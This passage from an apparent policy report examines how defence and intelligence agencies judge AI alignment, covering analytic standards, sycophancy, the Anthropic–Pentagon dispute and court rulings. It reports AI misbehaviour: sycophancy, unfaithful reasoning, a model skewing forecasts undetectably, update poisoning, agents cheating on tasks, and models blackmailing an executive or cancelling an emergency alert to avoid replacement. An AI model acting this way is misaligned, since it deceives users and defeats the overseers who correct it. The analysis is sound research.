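The House draft of the defence act deals with such tools more directly. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Guidelines are weaker than a review that can reject a system. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that the June memorandum already requires agencies to test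 their AI for security and reliability, but the memorandum is presidential policy, so a later president can withdraw it.

The law of war therefore requires only part of alignment. Commanders must be able to foresee and limit the effects of an attack, so they need systems that are reliable, predictable in operation and somewhat controllable. The reasons for a system's behaviour matter only insofar as they help commanders foresee and limit those effects. A drone that had learned to look for rotating metal objects instead of radars would be misaligned, but a commander could lawfully send it over an otherwise empty desert where the only rotating metal objects were radars.

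The law is less likely to cover the report-sorting agent that holds back early warnings, because the agent is not a weapon and may not contribute to any attack. It is also less likely to cover the failures that worry CNAS most, in which a model copies itself to outside computers or passes its faults on to its successors. Neither would be an attack, so no weapons review would test for them.

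## What intelligence analysis standards require

Weapons reviews are unlikely to cover an agent that withholds early warnings. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence agencies' analytic reports, comes closer to addressing this problem. It requires analysts to be honest about how sure they are, where their information came from and how it supports their conclusions, whatever the reader hopes to hear. Alignment researchers study much the same qualities in AI models.

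The directive was partly a response to an intelligence failure over Iraq. In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The public version left out phrases such as "we judge", so judgements looked like facts. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

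Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004 in response to this failure and to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act created a Director of National Intelligence, whose duties include keeping analysis objective. The director's office (ODNI) issued Directive 203 in 2007 and replaced it with the current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has had only technical amendments since.

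### Five standards and nine rules

Intelligence analysis must meet five standards. It must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine rules of "tradecraft". Under these rules, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, assess alternative explanations, and say when their judgements have changed. Their reports must be relevant to the customer, logically argued, as accurate as possible, and illustrated where that helps.

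Several of these requirements have a close counterpart in AI research:

| Requirement for analysis | Property a model would need |
|---|---|
| Independence from political considerations | Absence of sycophancy: the answer does not shift to suit the user |
| Uncertainty explained | Calibration: events the model calls 60% likely happen about 60% of the time |
| Sources described | Faithful citation: the source exists, supports the claim and informed the answer |
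| Reasoning explained | Faithful reasoning: the stated reasons are the real cause of the answer |

The last match is the loosest, because the directive requires evidence and coherent reasoning to support each judgement, and an analyst who starts from a hunch can comply by finding good evidence for it afterwards. But the directive also calls for analysts to work with "awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning", which is closer to what researchers want from a model.

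### The difference between "likely" and "very likely"

In 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates at the CIA, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Directive 203 prevents this confusion by tying each term to a range:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
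|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in the evidence is separate from the likelihood of an event. To avoid confusion, analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

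Forecasters often measure the accuracy of such probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast *q* and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for reporting anything other than *p*.

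Suppose a minister hopes that a rival government will fall this year, and the real chance is 60%. An analyst who honestly reports 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, where lower is better. Reporting 90% to please the minister raises the expected score to 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. In the directive's terms, the analyst would only have changed "likely" to "very likely".

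The minister may still prefer the second report, both because it is welcome and because it will usually score better. The government will fall in six cases out of ten, and each time the 90% forecast will score 0.01 against the honest forecast's 0.16, where lower is better. Over 30 such forecasts, the honest analyst would have the better total score about 95% of the time, but few customers track scores for that long. Many judgements, such as what a foreign leader privately intends, never have a clear outcome to score.

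A model could avoid bad scores by calling everything a roughly even chance, which always scores 0.25. The directive rules this out too, because analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models largely rank probability words in the same order people do, but they don't seem to attach the same numbers to them. A model's "likely" may therefore not mean 55–80%, and an agency would be safer asking for a percentage and converting it into a word with the table. Asking the same question repeatedly is a poor check, since a model's consistency was only loosely related to its calibration.

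### How training on approval produces flattery

A model can also know the right probability and report a more welcome one. Developers may cause this without meaning to when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that score well with people. Suppose, with invented figures, that people choose the answer that agrees with them 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. Under the usual mathematical model of such choices, the agreeable answer's score is higher by

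ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2.

Training can turn a slight preference among the raters into a strong habit in the model. It rewards the higher score but applies a penalty of strength *β* when the model moves away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, this multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by *e*^(0.2/*β*). If *β* is 0.1, a model that used to give each answer half the time will give the agreeable one 88% of the time.

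*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer human raters preferred. Post-training can also worsen calibration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before this stage and much less closely afterwards.

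In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's later account, explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

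An agency that judged models by user satisfaction could make the same mistake. Analysts already face some of this pressure. Edmondson, a naval intelligence analyst, argues in the essay *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and easy reading make restraint harder to sustain, and that the harm rarely appears as an immediate error.

*SycEval* (2025), by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, measured sycophancy by challenging three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%, so most of the changes were improvements. Challenges that included a made-up citation were the most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one, which should concern an agency whose adversaries forge documents.

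*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (released in 2025, published in *Science* in 2026), studied personal advice. Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Commercial pressure alone may therefore not remove sycophancy, which supports the claim that companies underinvest in alignment.

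Neither study involved intelligence work, and newer models may flatter less. An agency could test a model for flattery without knowing the right answer by giving it the same reports twice, once with a note that the reader favours military action and once with a note that the reader opposes it. If the model estimates the chance of an attack at 80% in the first case and 55% in the second, the 25-point gap comes from the note about the reader, because the evidence is the same.

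### Sources and reasons

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks researchers how to verify that a model follows Directive 203. The staff wants to use models that retrieve and summarise documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. But these models can invent sources and give different answers to the same question, and the staff notes that nobody would trust a human analyst who did that.

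An invented source is fairly easy to catch because a clerk or a program can look it up. Checking that a real document supports the claim takes longer but is still routine. It is much harder to tell whether the document influenced the answer. A tester can remove the document and ask the question again. If the judgement stays the same, the document may have had no influence, or the other documents may have been enough to support the same judgement without it.

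A model's stated reasoning raises the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. If a model adopted a general's opinion this way and wrote a respectable argument for it, a reviewer could check every step and still not learn why the model had chosen that conclusion.

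### Tests on intelligence-style problems

Most tests in this area measure analytic skill more than honesty. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that models of the time summarised documents well but struggled with in-depth analysis. Even after repeated changes to the prompts, they did not speculate properly about hidden connections. In one case a model treated two people as the same person because their names were similar, a mistake that could put an innocent person under suspicion.

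*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) tested models on a small exercise in forming hypotheses about possible terrorist activity from ten documents. It compared the models with novices recruited online, and compared letting a model work freely with having it follow set steps. It scored models on whether they extracted the relevant facts and matched the hypotheses in an answer key. Real analysts have no answer key, and a professional tool should be held to a higher standard than novice performance.

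A much larger test is directly relevant to the directive's rule about alternatives. *Before the Action* (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to propose hypotheses in 988 cases, once without help and once with techniques from an intelligence manual. In one of these techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts compare several explanations with the evidence and look for facts that would rule each one out. Another AI model judged the results, and the study checked that model's verdicts against human preferences and an outside measure of quality. The outside measure matters because both people and AI judges may prefer a hypothesis just because it sounds good.

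### How agencies apply the standards to AI

Intelligence Community Directive 505, which ODNI issued in January 2025, requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow the analytic standards in Directive 203. Staff remain accountable for any analysis they base on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject what it produces. Agencies must audit their AI and keep testing it for unexpected changes in performance. They must also tell recipients of data, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced it, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent this.

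ODNI's standard for citing AI was signed on 2 December 2024, according to Federal News Network. It tells intelligence officers how to cite AI-generated reports and services, including generative AI (MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*). The citations usefully show readers that AI contributed, but they do not make the content faithful to its sources.

Directive 505's rules on risk had to incorporate a 2024 presidential memorandum, but the White House rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026. The directive's link to Directive 203 does not depend on that memorandum. The president also ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. The order does not mention analytic standards, so it is unclear whether the methods will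 cover calibration and sycophancy.

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced plans for AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved in writing it. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, later argued that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the agency has to move fast (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, 2026).

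A program that checks drafts could be useful because it could easily spot a missing probability or a paragraph that mixes confidence with likelihood. If the same model also wrote the draft, however, it might miss its own bias both when writing and when checking. A model that drafts the key judgements, which are a report's main conclusions, would also shape what the analyst thinks about next, despite Ellis's promise that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts".

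Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the National Intelligence University, similarly warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that analysts may give too much weight to AI text because it sounds authoritative, and that current tradecraft has no method for validating a machine's judgements. Pfaff would require analysts to separate AI contributions from their own, record their prompts and use several models so that analysts do not all converge on one view. The Belfer Center (2024) had already urged ODNI to update Directive 203 and clarify who owns the analysis when AI helps to write it.

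Directive 505 does not apply when an agency tests a product only to decide whether to buy it, so it does not require the agency to check at that stage whether the model supports the analytic standards. The Pentagon's planned objectivity benchmark is the closest thing to a purchasing test for honesty. No intelligence agency appears to have published results from testing a model against the nine rules.

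### What reviewers can and cannot catch

Human analysts break the standards too. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 reports from the previous decade because its leaders judged that they did not meet standards for tradecraft and political independence. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds. The agency released three of them, which covered white extremist women, gay rights activists in the Middle East and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic.

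Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, sees political pressure coming from the opposite direction, arguing that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to keep quiet. This dispute matters for AI because developers can't train or test a model for political independence until somebody decides which answers count as independent. A model trained on the judgments of one administration's reviewers might learn to please that administration.

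Human analysts also make mistakes, so perfection is an unreasonable standard for AI. A fairer test would be an uplift study of the kind CSIS proposes, scored by the agencies' own reviewers. But the reviewers' methods also need improvement. In *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, van Gelder (2019) questioned the efficiency of ODNI's scale for rating reports against the standards, and how the scale treated expertise.

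Directive 203 also gives human analysts a protection from pressure that models lack. An analyst whose boss wants a different conclusion can go to an ombuds, an independent official who looks into complaints about bias and politicisation. Training can push a model toward certain conclusions before it reaches the agency. Users of the agreeable GPT-4o could complain because its flattery was obvious, but a small shift from "likely" to "very likely" would be much harder to notice.

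The larger limitation is that the directive governs reports and their writers, not the objective a tool has learned. The report-sorting agent that discards vague warnings undermines the requirement to use all available sources. Yet an analyst who relies on it could still write a report with careful probabilities, real citations and a fair discussion of alternatives, using only the reports the agent kept.

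A deceptive model could pass the same checks. Suppose it forecasts 1,000 events that each have a 60% chance, reports 990 of the forecasts honestly and raises ten important ones to 90%. Each false forecast adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score for that event, so the average over all 1,000 rises by only 0.0009. Chance typically moves that average by about 0.003, so the score would not reveal the deception.

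An agency can still comply with the directive by having an analyst check everything the model does. If checking takes as long as doing the work unaided, the model saves no time, so the adoption argument is stronger here than it was for the law of war. Better ways to find out why a model produced a judgement would shorten the checking. But an agency under time pressure can also shorten it by checking less, and the finished reports might look just as good.

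## What defence agencies bought, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If defence agencies need honest and predictable models as much as their rules imply, a company that works hard on alignment should win their business. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, did win it for a while. But over the winter of 2025–26 it told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and by March the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk to national security. The two sides were also arguing about who decides how the military uses what it buys, so the dispute is an imperfect test of whether buyers reward alignment.

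### What the companies sell

In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, though a company may receive much less. All four have a product line for government: Claude Gov, Gemini for Government, OpenAI for Government and Grok for Government. Pentagon staff can also use commercial models through the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil.

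Claude Gov is the best documented of these because Anthropic later sued. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, its government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance.

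The civilian version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. The second layer is much weaker in Claude Gov, where the monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The military's usage policy was looser than the civilian one, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban or of seeing what the military did with the model.

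The Pentagon therefore got mostly the training from Anthropic's safety research, along with advice about what Claude could not yet do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a January 2026 email that the company's proposed limits came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The Pentagon wanted the model more than the advice. Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

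### How the dispute unfolded

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth extended that demand to all AI contracts in January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

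Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake might cause. Its main argument against surveillance was that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, though it also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous weapons, but they would not remove the main objection to surveillance and might strengthen it.

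Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

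At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater", but a competitor's opinion is weak evidence of how well the layer works.

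The Pentagon gave its formal reasons afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, its technology chief. Michael called Claude a "black box" under the control of a hostile party and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. He thought the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, wanted a say in operational decisions, criticised the Pentagon in the press and questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation. All four reasons concern Anthropic's conduct, not a test that Claude failed. In public, Michael said that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain.

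Michael's complaint about operational decisions had some basis. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that if the military needed an exception to one of the bans, it would have to call the company in real time. No commander would want to depend on being able to reach a supplier. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. But the policy alone would still have restricted a commander who needed one of the banned uses.

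### Two laws and two rulings

Both sides can claim to have won in court because Hegseth labelled Anthropic under two different laws, as the company noted in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic challenged the two labels in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ruled | Judge Lin in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | The DC Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
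| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld |

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and stubborn bargaining does not make a supplier an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing. Her ruling allowed the Pentagon to buy AI from other suppliers.

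Lin relied on technical evidence, which the government did not rebut, to assess whether Anthropic could cut off supply. A deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic cannot see into it, change it or switch it off. An update means replacing the whole model. Before each replacement, the Pentagon and its cloud providers run their own tests, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy the new model. The government changed its argument in response to this evidence. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates, and government lawyers eventually argued that they feared Anthropic would "poison" a future version.

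Research on sleeper agents shows that poisoning is technically possible, and ordinary tests before deployment might not find it. Lin may have trusted those tests too much. But any supplier could poison its model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

Some of the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying they were "very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model. The government's lawyers also told Lin's court that the section 3252 label would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges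 to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A poisoned model used this way could do plenty of damage by writing code with hidden flaws.

The DC Circuit gave the Pentagon more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition of a risk under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch but thought this irrelevant, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

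Hegseth's own purchasing rules strengthen that argument. Under those rules, the military wants each new model within 30 days of release, so it must trust the maker again every time and has less time for the tests that might justify that trust. If it instead kept one tested version of Claude for five years, it would have little to fear from the maker.

The majority also treated refusals as a question of dependable supply. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin had considered one of these incidents,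 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and given it little weight. The agency had been using the civilian version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears in the law beside words like "sabotage". In her view, the law does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

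Her warning matters for safety research because all developers shape what their models will and will not do. Under the majority's reading, a company that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, as some legal scholars want, might be exposed if the model sometimes refused lawful ones too. But the majority relied on both Anthropic's training methods and its refusal of a contract term, so a company that signs the "any lawful use" clause is probably safe.

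The rulings do not contradict each other. The DC Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but its own decision keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

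### Two meanings of controllable

Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they wanted AI that the military could control. Anthropic feared that Claude would make lethal mistakes or collect more than its user intended, while the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would restrict or change Claude. "Controllable" can mean that a model does not act on aims of its own, or that its vendor cannot limit or alter it.

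An intelligence agency could own a copy of the weights for the report-sorting agent that holds back vague early warnings, run the agent on a sealed network and have a contract that allows any lawful use. The vendor would then have no control over how the agency used the agent, but the agent would still hide the warnings. Another vendor could supply an agent that forwards every warning, but forbid the agency to use it on Americans' private messages. That agent would do exactly what its user asks within the permitted work, but the agency would still depend on the vendor's terms.

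The two problems also have different remedies. An agency can reduce its dependence on a vendor with contract terms, its own copy of the weights and a second supplier, but these measures don't show whether a model has learned the wrong objective. To detect and correct that, the agency needs testing, alignment training and perhaps interpretability. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House asks for both kinds of control, covering steerability as well as interference by vendors.

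The judges sometimes conflated the two. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model "is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Supporters of the adoption argument would agree with both remarks. But large language models in general are unpredictable, so the Pentagon would have the same problem with whichever model replaced Claude.

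Independence from the vendor can make a model harder to control. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or Claude Gov's risk scores, which prevents it from interfering with an operation but also from noticing when the model starts to misbehave. The bill by Senators Banks and Gillibrand relies on companies to report such behaviour, but a company may learn of it late when the model runs on a classified network.

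Backdoor detection serves both military security and alignment. If the Pentagon could find hidden behaviour in a new model, it would not have to guess at the supplier's loyalty, and it could also more easily find harmful behaviour that nobody planted. The government's final argument in court, that a vendor might secretly poison an update, is a good reason to pay for such research. The Pentagon responded by removing the vendor, which was quicker but did not improve its ability to check the next vendor's models.

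The dispute may also make other suppliers less willing to disclose doubts about their models. Anthropic told the Pentagon what its product could not safely do, and refused to sell it for that purpose. Engineers expect the same of a company that makes cranes or aircraft. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that it has its own reviewers for autonomous weapons and can judge reliability for itself, and that Anthropic did more than warn when it insisted on prohibiting that use. But the penalty was far larger than the loss of a contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the label and the related bans could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

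### Claude at war

The military relied on Claude in combat during the dispute. Central Command used it to rank targets in the campaign against Iran, through Maven, a system built by the data-analysis company Palantir. The campaign began on 28 February, the day after the president's order to stop using Anthropic's products.

An earlier operation had helped cause the break. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny, Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon imposed the label, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to the use of its technology in the operation. Lin noted that Michael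 had identified no step Anthropic took to stop that use.

The use of Claude in Iran did not obviously break Anthropic's terms, since people still decided on the strikes. But it counts against a strong form of the adoption argument, because Central Command let a model that nobody fully understands help choose targets without waiting for interpretability research. It may have judged that Claude was good enough with people checking its work, or Claude may have been too deeply embedded in Maven to remove at the start of a war. Either way, a lack of trust did not prevent this use, though it may still limit uses where nobody checks each target.

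It is also hard to believe that commanders expected sabotage, because six months would then have been a long time to leave Claude in a targeting system. When the DC Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, it cited the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). At the time, the military was using the technology that the label was meant to remove.

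None of this shows that Claude performed well. Nobody has published how many of the targets it ranked were correct, so people outside the military can learn little from its wartime record, which should be the best evidence available to a buyer.

### Whether a buyer can compare vendors

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested whether commercial models would identify military targets. About half did so immediately when asked, and almost all did once the researchers said it was for a game, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026).

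A developer that wants to keep civilians from planning attacks would count those answers as failures, while a military buyer might count the refusals as failures. The buyer would also have reason to worry that a model is hard to predict if its answer depends on a story about a game. The study gives evidence of how easily people can talk models out of refusing, but not of which model finds the right targets, and the Pentagon's versions may behave differently from the commercial ones.

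Gray Swan, a security company, measured something closer to alignment. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

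The large differences between models are probably meaningful, but the small ones may not be, because there were only 25 scenarios. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. One scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's. On the same assumption, Grok must have cheated at least some of the time in 13 or more scenarios to reach 50.9%.

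Google's two models are almost as far apart as any pair in the table, so a buyer who chose by company could get either a fairly honest agent or the worst one listed. The Pentagon's label applies to a company and all its products, but if the aim is dependable behaviour, it is better to judge each model separately.

By this measure, the Pentagon excluded a company whose model rarely cheats and had also given a contract to one whose model cheats about half the time. The figures don't prove that it chose badly, because they appeared nine months after the label and describe commercial versions of newer models on tasks that may not resemble military work. They do suggest that nobody was buying on this basis. The record of the dispute also suggests this, since Michael did not base his case against Anthropic on a comparison of how models behave.

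The Pentagon could make a better comparison itself. It already tests each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work and compares the results with those from earlier models and people. Running the same tests on every supplier's model would be a modest extension, although a model that detects a test might behave better during it than in service.

Even then, one score would not settle the matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers put 1,000 lawful questions to two models. Model A answers 990 and gets 50 wrong, while model B answers 700, gets 7 wrong and refuses the rest. Model A gives 940 correct answers and model B gives 693. If each correct answer is worth *v* and each wrong one costs *c*, model A is the better purchase when

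247*v* > 43*c*,

which means when a wrong answer does less than about six times as much harm as a correct one does good. That is likely for a memo that somebody will proofread, and very unlikely for a target. An office that writes reports to Congress and an office that plans strikes could look at the same results and sensibly buy from different companies.

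## How security officials read demonstrations of misalignment

In March 2026, Emil Michael based his case against Anthropic on the company's conduct, but he could also have cited the behavior of its model, Claude. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had published an experiment in which Claude and other companies' models blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down.

The adoption argument depends on demonstrations of misalignment influencing the people who set security requirements. The evidence of how they have reacted is anecdotal. It comes from talks, hearings, interviews and a few official documents, and people who speak publicly about AI risk may not be typical of their agencies.

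### The blackmail experiment

For the study "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. As Salib (2025) describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, a model typically had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and could read the company's messages and send its own. The messages showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace the model at 5 p.m. and was having an affair.

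*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives a range for leading models that starts at 65%, so some other models did it less often.

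Another scenario tested whether a model would betray the company even when the model itself faced no threat. The company had changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal, and an apparent competitor asked for confidential plans. All 16 models leaked documents, at rates ranging from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or more for GPT-4.1 and several others.

In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was stuck in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

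In control versions without the threat of replacement, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in one run out of a hundred, so the threat caused the blackmail. Misbehavior did not require a conflict of goals, since models still misbehaved at high rates when they had no assigned goal and learned that their replacement would share their aims.

### Whether the scenario was too contrived

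Anthropic's researchers conceded that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm". In some versions, for example, the emails showed that other employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. Salib thinks that, without those emails, many of the models would have tried persuasion first.

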